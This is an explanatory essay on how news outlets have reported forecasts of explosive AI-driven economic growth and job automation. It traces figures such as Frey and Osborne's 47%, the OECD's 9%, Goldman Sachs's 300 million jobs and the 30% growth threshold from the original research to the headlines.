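# How popular media present explosive AI-driven growth and automation scenarios

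## What explosive growth means and how news reports present it

Some economists and AI forecasters use "explosive growth" to mean growth in the world economy of about 30% or more a year, roughly ten times today's rate. The world economy has never grown that fast. Those who take the idea seriously think AI that can do nearly all human work could cause such growth. They argued about it for some years in working papers and long technical reports before journalists, podcasters and politicians picked it up, usually along with the claim that AI will soon take over a large part of paid work. Most people encounter these claims as a headline or a single number, with little of the reasoning behind them.

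### Thirty percent a year

Explosive growth means very fast growth in gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, set the threshold at more than 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, used a stricter definition that requires output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes rebounds after a fall in output. If a war halved world output and it then grew by 40% in a year, growth would pass the 30% threshold even though the world was still poorer than before the war.

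Growth compounds, so the difference between 2% and 30% a year is larger than it looks. Output doubles in about 35 years at 2% and in about 2.6 years at 30%. After a decade, an economy growing at 2% a year is 22% larger than it was, and one growing at 30% is nearly 14 times as large.

The 2% figure is about the rate at which income per person in the United States has grown for 150 years, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Electricity, the car and the computer did not change that rate for long. World output grows somewhat faster, at around 3%, because population rises and poorer countries catch up, and "ten times" is relative to this world rate.

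### Why machines that replace workers could speed growth up

Economists usually describe production as having two main inputs, labour and capital (machines, buildings and other equipment). A society can add capital by saving part of what it produces, but it cannot add workers that way. If the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine helps less than the last because somebody has to run it, so growth eventually depends on better technology.

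If machines could do everything a worker does, a firm that wanted another engineer could buy chips and electricity instead of hiring one. Investment could then produce labour as well as capital, and each year's output could pay for more of both. This is the core of the case for explosive growth, and the remaining question is how fast the process would run.

The simplest version fits in one line. With every task automated, people are no longer needed for production, and

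output = A × capital,

where A is the amount that one unit of capital produces in a year. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe A as the number of machines a machine can build per year. Let people save a fixed share of output, s, and let a fixed share of the capital, d, wear out each year. New capital is then s × A × capital, worn-out capital is d × capital, and the growth rate is

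s × A − d.

With fixed technology, nothing in that expression changes over time, so growth settles at a constant rate. For example, an economy with 100 machines, A at 0.4, a savings rate of 25% and wear of 5% produces the equivalent of 40 machines in a year. People turn 10 of those into new machines and consume the rest, while 5 old machines wear out, leaving 105. The number of machines grows by 5% every year after that too.

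Five percent growth would be remarkable for a rich country, but it is far below the 30% threshold. To reach that threshold with the same savings and wear, A would have to be 1.4, meaning that machines would produce 140% of their own value every year. Full automation therefore leads to explosive growth only if the machines are cheap compared with what they produce, as Erdil and Besiroglu think AI workers could be.

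As technology improves, however, A rises and so does the growth rate. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, shows that if technology improves at a steady rate g, output grows at g + s × A − d. In the example above, with A improving by 2% a year, growth starts at 7% and passes 30% after about 60 years, an acceleration too gradual to be likely front-page news.

The dramatic results appear when AI also does the research. More output then buys more AI researchers, they improve A faster, and a higher A means more output. Aghion and colleagues showed that if AI completely replaces people in producing new ideas, income in their model becomes infinite by a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Real income cannot be infinite, so the equations must stop describing the world some time before that date. The result does show that nothing inside the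 model slows growth down.

New ideas tend to get harder to find. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that growth explodes only if the feedback from research and rising output is strong enough to overcome these diminishing returns. In one of their simulations, the feedback is strong enough to produce a singularity within six years.

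News stories often confuse explosive growth with a singularity. An economy growing at a steady 30% a year would meet the definition of explosive growth without ever approaching a singularity.

### Acemoglu's estimate: under 0.7% in ten years

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, asked the narrower question of how much AI would add to productivity over the coming decade, given what experiments had already measured. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first circulated in 2024, relies on a standard result in economics called Hulten's theorem. For modest changes, the gain to the whole economy equals the share of activity affected times the average saving there. Similarly, if petrol takes up 4.6% of a family's spending and its price falls by 14%, the family is better off by about 0.6%.

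Those are also Acemoglu's numbers. He started from an estimate that AI could do or help with about 20% of the work in the American economy, and expected that firms would find it profitable to use AI for a little under a quarter of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. Experiments in which people used chatbots for writing and customer service suggested that AI cut labour costs by about 27%. Labour is only part of what a task costs, so the saving on the whole task is about 14%. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.14 gives roughly 0.0065, so productivity would be less than 0.7% higher after a decade. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, reported in an article on the paper that gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total output, would rise slightly more, by around 1%.

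The growth models arrive at 30% a year, and Acemoglu's calculation at less than 1% in ten years. The arithmetic is correct in both, and the assumption that matters most is whether AI replaces people outright. In the growth models it does, in research as well as the rest of the economy, and investment can then multiply the workforce. Acemoglu's calculation treats AI as a tool that makes some tasks somewhat cheaper, and both of his inputs, the 4.6% and the 14% saving, follow from that. The 4.6% alone doesn't explain the whole gap, because raising it to 100% while keeping the 14% saving would still give only 14% over the decade.

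Those inputs rest on evidence from 2023, when the tools being tested were early chatbots, and they have dated quickly. In May 2026, Jones told an audience at Stanford that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had beaten every human on the company's own two-hour coding exam. Acemoglu's formula is also very sensitive to its inputs. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated an extra 0.7 percentage points of productivity growth a year, compared with his figure of under 0.1. Even the higher estimate is far below explosive growth.

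Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) builds on the same framework and adds a timetable for how quickly firms adopt AI. It warns that data on AI's early effects are limited and that new data could change the estimates significantly. As Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* points out, earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic statistics, so productivity figures that don't yet show an effect are weak evidence that AI will have little effect.

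### Bottlenecks

Most economists consider the relevant case to be somewhere between AI doing a few percent of tasks and AI doing all of them. In this case, AI does a great deal but cannot speed up some things, which economists call bottlenecks, or weak links.

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. Jones estimates that if AI made software free and unlimited tomorrow, the country would be only about 2% richer, because food, housing, transport and medical care would be as scarce as before. Jones and Tonetti take the same logic to its limit. When tasks depend on one another closely enough, and all but one are unlimited, total output equals the output of the remaining task. Computers followed this pattern. A desktop machine today has about 100 million times the transistors that people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

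In another, much bolder illustrative calculation by Jones, AI takes over all cognitive labour, which makes up half of everything that goes into production, and GDP ends up 19% higher. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, summarises the calculation. The 19% is a one-time rise in the level of output, so readers cannot work out the growth rate from a report that leaves out the period. Spread over twenty years, the rise adds less than one percentage point a year to growth, but in a single year it would equal about nine years of growth at the usual 2%.

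Land and raw materials are a different kind of bottleneck, because AI cannot create more of them. Trammell and Korinek work through a case in which these resources account for 5% of production. Growth then does not accelerate without limit to a singularity, but it still settles at a steady rate more than ten times the old one, so it remains more or less explosive.

Modellers disagree about how tight the bottlenecks are, which is an empirical question. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report simulations from a model built by the research group Epoch AI. They found bottlenecks weaker than they had expected, and growth in the model could already exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. Jones and Tonetti fitted their own model to American data since the 1950s and found the reverse, though their results depend heavily on which past trend they extend. If AI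 continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in their model reaches just 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite, but only around 2060.

### What to look for in a news story

A reporter writing about a paper like that has to choose which result to put first. This is part of what media researchers call framing, the choice of what to stress, whom to quote and which words to use, which suggests how readers should understand the story. Framing need not involve any error. In the abstract of the 2026 article, Jones calls it "distinctly possible" that AI will make growth accelerate, then explains that weak links will delay the gains. The headline of the blog post about the article says that the effects will be modest for a decade or two, which is a fair account of half of the abstract. A headline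 saying that a Stanford economist expects AI to change the world far more than the internet did would also be fair, because Jones told the audience that in May.

A story's sourcing matters at least as much. Many of the boldest claims come from people who work at AI companies or in the forecasting and research groups close to them. Company heads know about systems that outsiders have not seen, but they also raise money based on what those systems may do. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, describes frequent articles forecasting a grim future for office work and adds that AI leaders often amplify the fear. Qualifications are also easily lost. The brief says Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs, but his warning was about half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

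Expertise is a subtler problem, because an engineer can be an excellent guide to what next year's model will do without having any special knowledge of how it will affect output or wages. An economist who last looked closely at AI in 2023 may understand those economic effects but have little idea what the model will be able to do. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will improve. Their study covered academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public.

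A news story may report a forecast or a scenario. A forecast states what its author expects, ideally with a date and a probability. Erdil and Besiroglu, for example, put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century at about even. A scenario describes one possible future, which its authors may not consider the most likely. Trammell and Korinek describe in detail how AI could transform growth but decline to say how probable any of it is.

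Model results are especially easy to misreport because they come as precise numbers for specific years. On its default settings, the Epoch AI model gives growth of 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho say in the same article that they consider this extremely unlikely to be right, and that they built the model for broad insights rather than precise predictions. The headline "Economists' model shows 23% growth by 2027" would accurately describe the model's output but badly mislead anyone who took it for the economists' opinion.

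Exposure, by contrast, is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or help with. An exposure figure includes no date and no prediction that the job will disappear. A translator and a surgeon's secretary may both have highly exposed jobs, and one may lose the job while the other gets through more work. Even specialist outlets confuse exposure with forecasts. The MIT Sloan article on Acemoglu opens by noting the many dramatic forecasts in AI research, but its first example is a measure of exposure, the International Monetary Fund's figure that AI will affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide.

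With these distinctions in hand, a reader can put the same questions to any story about AI and explosive growth or mass automation:

- Where did the claim begin, and was it a forecast, a scenario, a model result or a measure of exposure?
- Who carried it to a wider public?
- What did the headline and the opening lines stress?
- Whom did the reporter quote, and what did those people know or stand to gain?
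- Which of the original conditions, dates and probabilities survived?
- What did critics reply, and were they answering the authors or the version in the news?
- What followed, in markets, in politics or in public opinion?

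## How estimates of job exposure became headlines about job losses

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American writers, scientists and activists, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that computers and self-regulating machines were about to break the link between work and income. Its members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. They expected "almost unlimited productive capacity" that would need less and less human labour, but declined to say exactly how fast it would come. Their evidence was fairly modest. Unemployment was stuck at around 5.5%, and output per hour of work was rising by a little over 3.5% a year. The trade magazine *Advertising Age* printed the full text, and a White House lawyer sent a courteous reply. A magazine article of the time, reposted by CESJ (2012), an American group that campaigns for wider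 ownership of capital, called the signatories "far-out thinkers". *Confronting Automation*, a historian's paper on the period, describes an "automation panic" among the press and the public. Unemployment later fell below 4% in 1966.

The memorandum had no single number that could fit in a headline. The automation scare of the 2010s had one, 47%.

### Seventy occupations labelled by hand

The number comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford. They wanted to know which American occupations computers could take over, given recent advances in machine learning and robotics. Firms had barely begun to use the technology, so Frey and Osborne couldn't answer the question from past employment data and started from expert judgement.

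For "The Future of Employment" (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne met with a group of machine-learning researchers, read the official descriptions of 70 occupations and asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the work, given enough data. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought computers could do all of its tasks and a 0 otherwise, and labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

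That left 632 occupations without a label. To fill them in, Frey and Osborne turned to O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that rates what each occupation demands of people. They picked nine ratings, among them manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others, to represent the things they thought computers did badly: handling objects in messy surroundings, creating things and dealing with people. A statistical classifier then learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the nine ratings went together with the labels. For every occupation it turned the ratings into a score, f, and the score into a probability:

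probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)).

A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 3 gives about 95%. The classifier could also pick up combinations, such as a rating that matters only when another one is high.

To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation that the experts had marked automatable and one that they had not, it ranked the first as more automatable about 89% of the time. That is a good result, but it only measures agreement with the experts. Nobody could check in 2013 whether the experts were right about the future of the 70 occupations, and Frey and Osborne treated their labels as uncertain measurements.

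The experts had marked waiters' work as not automatable, but the classifier rated it as automatable. Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote in *Automation and the future of work* that events had proved the classifier right, because Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016. Eatsa closed its last restaurants in 2019.

In the last step, Frey and Osborne sorted the occupations into high risk (a probability above 70%), medium risk and low risk (below 30%), and added up how many Americans had worked in each group in 2010. The shares were 47%, 19% and 33%, and the first became the famous figure. Every worker in a high-risk occupation counts toward it, so an occupation with a million workers adds all of them at a probability of 71% and none at 69%. The 47% is therefore the share of 2010 employment in occupations to which the classifier assigned a probability above 70% of being automatable.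 It doesn't account for whether a machine would be cheaper than a worker, or for any new jobs.

Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk occupations were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and that they made no attempt to forecast how the mix of occupations would change. On the same page as the 47%, however, they suggested treating the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the high-risk occupations likely to be automated "relatively soon". They expected a first wave of automation to replace most workers in transport and logistics and most office support staff. This reads as a forecast, so journalists had some excuse for treating it as one.

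### From "potentially automatable" to "will be automated"

The estimate began to be reported as a prediction before most reporters could see the paper. MIT Technology Review's *Report Suggests Nearly Half of U.S. Jobs Are Vulnerable to Computerization* (2013) appeared on 12 September, when the study was not yet online, and gave the figure as 45%. Its text described those jobs as "at high risk" within two decades and included the caveat that regulation and cheap labour would affect the pace, but its subheading read that 45% of America's occupations "will be automated within the next 20 years".

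The science-fiction and futurism blog io9 had that article as its only source. Gizmodo's *45 percent of American jobs will be done by computers*, the resulting item, kept the subheading's certainty and added "in 20 years" to the end of the sentence. io9 also told readers that engineering jobs were included, directly above a quoted passage that listed engineering among the fields that were harder to automate.

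In January 2014 *The Economist* used the final number in a leading article, writing that 47% of "today's jobs could be automated in the next two decades". The "could" is faithful to the source, but the sentence no longer limited the claim to the United States, and it changed "perhaps a decade or two" to two decades. HuffPost's *47% Of All Jobs Will Be Automated By 2034* credited the magazine and turned the two decades into a date. The article itself began with "could", so people who read only the headline, with its "will", saw a less careful claim.

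A few years later, the figure had become a job-loss rate. Big Think presented Art Bilger, a venture capitalist on a board at the Wharton business school, as an expert warning of the danger. He attributed to Oxford a forecast that all developed nations would see "job loss rates of up to 47%" within 25 years. The country, the period, and what the percentage measured had all changed since 2013.

British coverage used an estimate from Oxford and the consultancy Deloitte, which applied the method to the United Kingdom and put 35% of jobs at high risk. The Week's *One in three jobs at risk from robots* reported that one in three workers "could" be replaced, while its full headline included a question about which roles "will die out".

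The BBC's *Will a robot take your job?* let readers type in a job title and get the likelihood that it "could be automated within the next two decades". The percentage an accountant received expressed a classifier's confidence that accountancy resembled the occupations some experts had marked with a 1, but to the accountant it must have looked like the odds of being out of work by the 2030s. Alphr's *Accountants are screwed* treated it that way, introducing the BBC's list as evidence of a pressing threat of "mass unemployment".

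The study also reached policymakers, including some who were considering large changes to the welfare state. According to the New Statesman, President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and the Bank of England both adopted its method, and one of the chief architects of Finland's basic-income trial cited it. By 2019 the study had more than 4,300 citations on Google Scholar.

Critics often attacked the headline version. IndustryWeek's opinion piece *Nine Years on, Predicted AI Job Loss Hasn't Happened* (2022) described the paper as estimating that technology would probably eliminate 47% of American jobs within 20 years, then compared that prediction with actual employment. Employment is a fair test of the paper's remarks about a first wave but a poor test of the 47%, which concerns what machines could do, and in any case only nine of the twenty years had passed. Even the subtitle of Coelli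 and Borland's academic critique, *Behind the headline number* (2019), refers to the paper's "predictions of potential job loss".

### Why looking at tasks gave 9%

The best-known reply came from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), three economists working for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, they objected that machines take over tasks, and that two people with the same job title may do very different tasks. They estimated that 9% of jobs were automatable both in the United States and on average across 21 countries, ranging from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria.

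They reused Frey and Osborne's probabilities rather than asking experts again what computers can do, and assigned them to American workers in an international survey in which people report the tasks they do at work. They then used a regression to estimate how the probability varied with those tasks and with characteristics such as education, income and firm size. Finally, they used the result to predict a separate probability for each worker, and counted the workers at 70% or more.

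Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but in American data that Arntz and colleagues cite, only 24% of these clerks work without any group work or face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople had a probability of 92%, and only 4% of them work without either.

Suppose an office has ten bookkeepers. The occupation method gives each of them a 98% probability of automation, so all ten are above the 70% threshold for high risk. Suppose estimates for individual workers instead give 60% to the eight who deal with colleagues or clients and 90% to the two who work alone. The average falls by about a third, to 66%, but the number at high risk falls from ten to two. Something similar happened across the whole economy. Frey and Osborne's probabilities were clustered near 0 and 100%, while the individual estimates were closer to the middle, which moved many workers below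 the threshold.

Any regression would produce some of that movement, because its predictions vary less than the scores it is fitted to. The survey also recorded occupations only in broad groups, so each worker started with several possible Frey and Osborne scores, and an algorithm selected the best fit. The fall from 47% to 9% therefore partly reflects how people work and partly the method, so it does not show that computers can do only a fifth as much as Frey and Osborne thought.

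Osborne and Frey made a sharper complaint about the extra characteristics in the OECD model. They pointed out that it rates a woman with a doctorate who drives a taxi as safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. They also doubted that tasks vary much among cashiers or lorry drivers. Where tasks do vary, they argued, firms can simplify the work to suit the machine, much as farms with different soils all ended up using tractors. Their taxi example is a good objection. It is plausible that firms will simplify work over decades, but that doesn't help estimate how many jobs are automatable as they stand.

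The OECD published a second study in 2018, without the demographic variables, and estimated that 14% of jobs were at high risk of automation, meaning a risk above 70%. Another 32% had a risk of between 50% and 70%. If the threshold for high risk had been 50%, the estimate would have been 46%, almost the same as the one the study was supposed to correct.

Arntz and colleagues warned against treating even their 9% as a forecast, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology creates some jobs. Popular writers heeded this warning little more than they had Frey and Osborne's. The World Economic Forum's popular account of the study, *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016), answered "Well, probably not", which turns an estimate of how many jobs could be automated into reassurance about keeping one's job. Prospect reported the bookkeeper and retail examples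 and explained the difference in method well, but it also wrote that three-quarters of bookkeepers could not do their work without human contact. The data show only that they currently have some. A blog post at the London School of Economics called the OECD study "predictably underreported".

### "Our study wasn't even a prediction"

By 2018 Frey and Osborne were complaining that people had often taken their study to imply "an employment apocalypse". "Our study wasn't even a prediction," they wrote. In their view, it had shown only that the scope for automation was vast. They compared it with American farming, which employed over 40% of the workforce in 1900 and now employs less than 2%.

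The comparison shows that a large share of today's jobs can disappear without leaving the same share of people unemployed. But the shift it describes took most of a century, while the paper had mentioned a decade or two. The claim that the study "said nothing about the pace" of automation is also hard to reconcile with the paper's use of its probabilities as a rough timeline.

Frey's own wording also wavered. Seven years after the paper, Frey told the New Statesman that people had misunderstood the study, and that jobs at high risk of automation were different from jobs that would be automated. That distinction is correct and important, but it was less clear in 2013 than the two researchers later remembered. In the same interview, Frey defended the study as "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". Axios (2019), introducing a special edition on Frey's book about automation,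 wrote that the two researchers had set off everything from "robot hysteria to outraged denunciation".

### Goldman Sachs and 300 million jobs

The pattern returned in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. The Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, with colleagues, published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They estimated that generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation.

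The word "equivalent" matters because if AI could do a quarter of each of four people's work, that would count as one full-time job, even if all four stayed employed. Goldman's economists estimated that about two-thirds of American and European jobs were exposed to AI to some degree, and that AI could do up to a quarter of current work. But they assumed that AI would replace only 7% of workers in the United States, while assisting 63% and having little effect on the remaining 30%.

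The report's growth figure is also 7%, the amount by which AI could eventually raise annual world output above what it would otherwise be. Spread over ten years, this one-time rise would add a little under 0.7 percentage points a year to growth, so even a bank's optimistic estimate was far below explosive growth.

Goldman's productivity estimates cover a decade that begins once firms have widely adopted the technology, not in 2023, and its economists considered the timing of adoption hard to predict. The report does not support any claim that 300 million jobs will be lost by a given year.

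Major outlets reported the Goldman Sachs estimate differently. CNN wrote in its headline that 300 million jobs "could be affected", which is accurate but vague. The BBC's headline, "AI could replace equivalent of 300 million jobs", kept the awkward but necessary word "equivalent", and its opening lines mentioned new jobs and the projected 7% rise in output. An article on the Forbes website wrongly reported that Goldman had predicted 300 million jobs "will be lost or degraded". Carl Benedikt Frey, who by then had ten years' experience with such estimates, told the BBC that there was no way of knowing how many jobs generative AI would replace.

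The careful version was easier to find in 2023 than in 2013, and two of these three headlines kept the "could". The main things readers missed were the growth estimate and its conditions. The 300 million and 7% figures come from the same analysis, in which AI saves labour and so raises output, but a number of threatened jobs makes a far better headline than a modest rise in output at an uncertain date.

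### Exposure figures in 2025 and 2026

Newer indices usually state their limits more clearly. The Iceberg Index, which researchers at MIT and elsewhere released in late 2025, estimates that AI systems can already perform skills accounting for 11.7% of the wage value of American work. Its abstract says that the index captures technical exposure and does not measure displacement or the timing of adoption. CNBC's headline in November 2025 was "MIT study finds AI can already replace 11.7% of U.S. workforce". The headline presented a share of wage value as a share of the workforce, and exposure as replacement. Further down, the article included the researchers' caution that the index does not predict when or where jobs will disappear.

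A reporter who avoids that mistake still has to decide how much to trust the number. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) built another index at MIT, partly to find out how much such figures depend on choices that readers never see. They compared it with the most widely used benchmark. For that benchmark, a research team in 2023 had GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, judge whether AI could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. Economists were still using those ratings in 2026.

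AI could speed up many tasks only with extra software or after a company has connected the AI to its internal systems. On the benchmark, each of these tasks scores half a point, while a task that a chatbot can speed up directly scores a full point. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, and the usual headline number is how many people work in occupations that score above 0.5.

When the awkward tasks count for half a point, the benchmark puts 36.2 million American workers above that line. The number falls to 5.5 million if they count for nothing and rises to 74.1 million if they count for a full point. These totals range from about 4% to about 57% of the workers covered, even though GPT-4's judgements are the same in each case. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how many points are right, because the choice depends on how much credit to give today for software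 that nobody has built yet.

Their own index is less sensitive, but the version they adjusted to match how people use Anthropic's model Claude still produces estimates from 8.6 million to 45 million workers. The index also changes which occupations appear exposed. Court reporters drop from 0.96 on the benchmark to 0.21, and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, because so much of their work happens in person or in real time. Paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86. A newspaper's list of the most exposed occupations could therefore feature court reporters or paralegals, depending on which index it used. Mouchel and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes an exposure figure for use in policy also publish what the figure would have been under the alternative choices.

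## The forecast of 30% annual growth: from research report to The Economist

The 30% in stories about explosive growth began as part of a definition, whereas Frey and Osborne calculated their 47%. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drafted a report on when "transformative" AI might arrive, meaning AI that makes world output grow by about 20–30% a year. Cotra put the odds of its arrival at roughly 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Davidson, a colleague, thought these odds were high for an extraordinary claim and set out to check whether there were strong economic reasons to reject them.

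### One chance in ten, or three in ten

In June 2021, Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He multiplied a better than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time by a better than one-in-three chance that growth would then explode.

In an appendix, Davidson's best guess for the probability of explosive growth is about 30%, though he warns that on another day he might say as low as 15% or as high as 60%. He was fairly sure the probability was at least 10%, and 30% was closer to what he believed, so a reporter could have quoted either figure accurately. In the same appendix, he gives a probability of about 40% that income per person will grow at or below the bottom of its recent range. Unusually slow growth was therefore the most likely single outcome in the report that set the 30% growth threshold, because populations are growing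 more slowly and will supply fewer new researchers.

Davidson's summary for the funder's website, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), still gives a probability of at least 10% to explosive growth and at least 25% to a world economy that takes about 50 years to double.

Davidson also reported evidence against his own conclusion. In the most comprehensive survey of growth experts he could find, all of them thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Their answers suggested that they gave explosive growth a probability of well under 1%, but nobody had asked them about it directly or prompted them to think about AI. Davidson also noted that no major part of the economy was growing anywhere near 30% a year, and took this as a sign that explosive growth was unlikely within about twenty years.

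Early readers noticed the report's caution. One online reviewer found Davidson more sceptical of explosive growth than most people at Open Philanthropy. Benjamin Jones, who had co-written the paper showing that automated research could produce a singularity, called the report balanced.

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, wanted the report to help it decide how much to prioritize the risks of advanced AI. It already funded work on those risks, so a finding that explosive growth was plausible suited it. But it also published the odds of a slowdown and asked outside economists who might well have disagreed for reviews.

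The report predates ChatGPT, and its 30% chance of sufficiently advanced AI by late this century now looks low. For a reader who is nearly certain that such AI will arrive, the same calculation gives a probability of explosive growth of over a third.

### Raising the odds to about even

Two years later Erdil and Besiroglu, of the research group Epoch, estimated about even odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100. Open Philanthropy also supported this project, and Davidson gave feedback on it.

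Their most useful addition was a price. They asked how cheap an AI worker would have to be for growth to exceed 30% a year even if technology stopped improving. In their model the condition is

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. To estimate the actual cost, they started from a rough figure for the computation a human brain performs, about 3 × 10²² operations a year. In 2023 each dollar's worth of AI hardware could do about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a year. Dividing the first number by the second gives about $15,000. With a savings rate of 20%, which Western countries have managed in the past, the formula also gives about $15,000, so growth just reaches 30%.

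This assumes that software running on that much hardware could match an average American worker, and it leaves out the robots needed for physical work. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an industrial robot costs around $100,000 and that the price could fall a long way. If every AI worker needed a robot at that price, people would have to save over 80% of everything they produce, according to the formula. The calculation therefore makes explosive growth look quite plausible from automating office work, but much harder to achieve from automating physical work such as plumbing.

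They then considered nine counterarguments and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive, though they thought regulation might be. They conceded that their review was perhaps not very balanced, and that nobody should be highly confident of explosive growth.

In June 2023 Besiroglu debated explosive growth with Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, in the magazine *Asterisk*. In Clancy and Besiroglu's *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10–20%. Clancy was a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, which had funded Besiroglu's earlier paper.

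Clancy argued from a simple model in which inventing something takes many tasks, all of them essential. If machines take over half the tasks and people move to the other half, each remaining task gets twice as many people and invention goes twice as fast. But if each year machines take over only 1% of the tasks and invention gets 1% harder, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%, which is roughly what happened in the twentieth century despite extensive automation. Growth explodes only if automation speeds up sharply or reaches 100%. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to get in the way, including crops that need time to grow, clinical trials and planning permission.

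Besiroglu agreed that an explosion probably requires accelerating or full automation, and thought AI would deliver it. Earlier machines each took over a small part of production and forced firms to reorganise around them. An AI that can do whatever a person can could take over many tasks at once, and firms could add more of it by spending more on computing. Clancy replied that the computing power going into AI had already grown enormously without accelerating economic growth. That was a reasonable point in 2023, although both were discussing systems far more advanced than any that existed then.

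Their probabilities apply only if such systems arrive, which makes them easy to misread beside Davidson's.

| | Such AI arrives by 2100 | Explosive growth if it does | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | more than 30% | more than a third | more than 10% (best guess about 30%) |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | – | – | about even |
| Besiroglu in the debate | about 80% | 65% | 52% (the first two multiplied) |
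| Clancy in the debate | – | 10–20% | – |

Under the condition Clancy attaches to the 10–20% estimate, Davidson's estimate is more than a third. Davidson's 10% does not assume that condition, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Besiroglu's two estimates multiply to 52%, which matches the review's "about even". By the end of the debate, Besiroglu had replaced the 65% with a range of 25% to 75%.

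The threshold had also changed. Davidson's 30% is ten times the growth rate of world output. Clancy and Besiroglu used ten times the growth rate of income per person, which is about 20% a year, and required it to last at least a decade. Both thresholds can be described as "ten times faster", and later articles switch between them.

### Vox and the thousandfold increase

In 2024 the news site Vox presented the idea to a general audience. Its article drew on the review of growth models by Trammell and Korinek. The main skeptic in the article was Benjamin Jones, the economist who had found Davidson's report balanced. Vox wrote that growth of 30% a year would make people 1,000 times richer in 25 years.

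The right figure is 1.3 to the 25th power, or about 705. The 1,000 may come from rounding output's doubling time to two and a half years, which gives ten doublings in 25 years and multiplies income by 1,024. At 30% a year, output actually takes about 2.64 years to double, so fewer than ten doublings fit in 25 years.

This mistake matters little, since people would reach 1,000 times their starting income about 16 months later. The 25-year duration matters more, because Davidson's best guess of 30% was for a period of rapid growth lasting more than ten years, and ten years at 30% makes people about 14 times richer. Besiroglu had also specified at least a decade. Neither had given a probability for 25 years of such growth, and Davidson expected physical limits to end it eventually.

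### How The Economist told the story

*The Economist* put superintelligence on its cover in July 2025, with a leading article and two briefings inside. The leading article, *The economics of superintelligence*, told readers in its subtitle to expect "unprecedented upheaval" if Silicon Valley's predictions were even close to accurate. It began with the belief of technology bosses that AI would outdo the average person at all cognitive tasks within a few years, and argued that the claim needs thinking through even by people who doubt it. This reasoning is sound, because even a 10% chance of such a change deserves attention. But it also let the magazine leave out the odds, so readers who might plan differently for a 10% chance than for a 50% chance could not tell which was nearer.

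Henry Curr wrote the briefing on growth, *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?* (2025). The Economist's newsletter introduced it as the "more upbeat" of the two and described explosive growth as possible.

Curr opened with the history of world output, which grew by 0.1% a year in the seventeen centuries before 1700, by 0.5% a year from 1700 to 1820, by 1.9% at the end of the nineteenth century and by 2.8% on average in the twentieth. After these figures, annual growth of 20% or 30% looks like the next step. This is a short version of the first argument in Davidson's report, that growth has risen tenfold before and nobody should rule out another tenfold rise.

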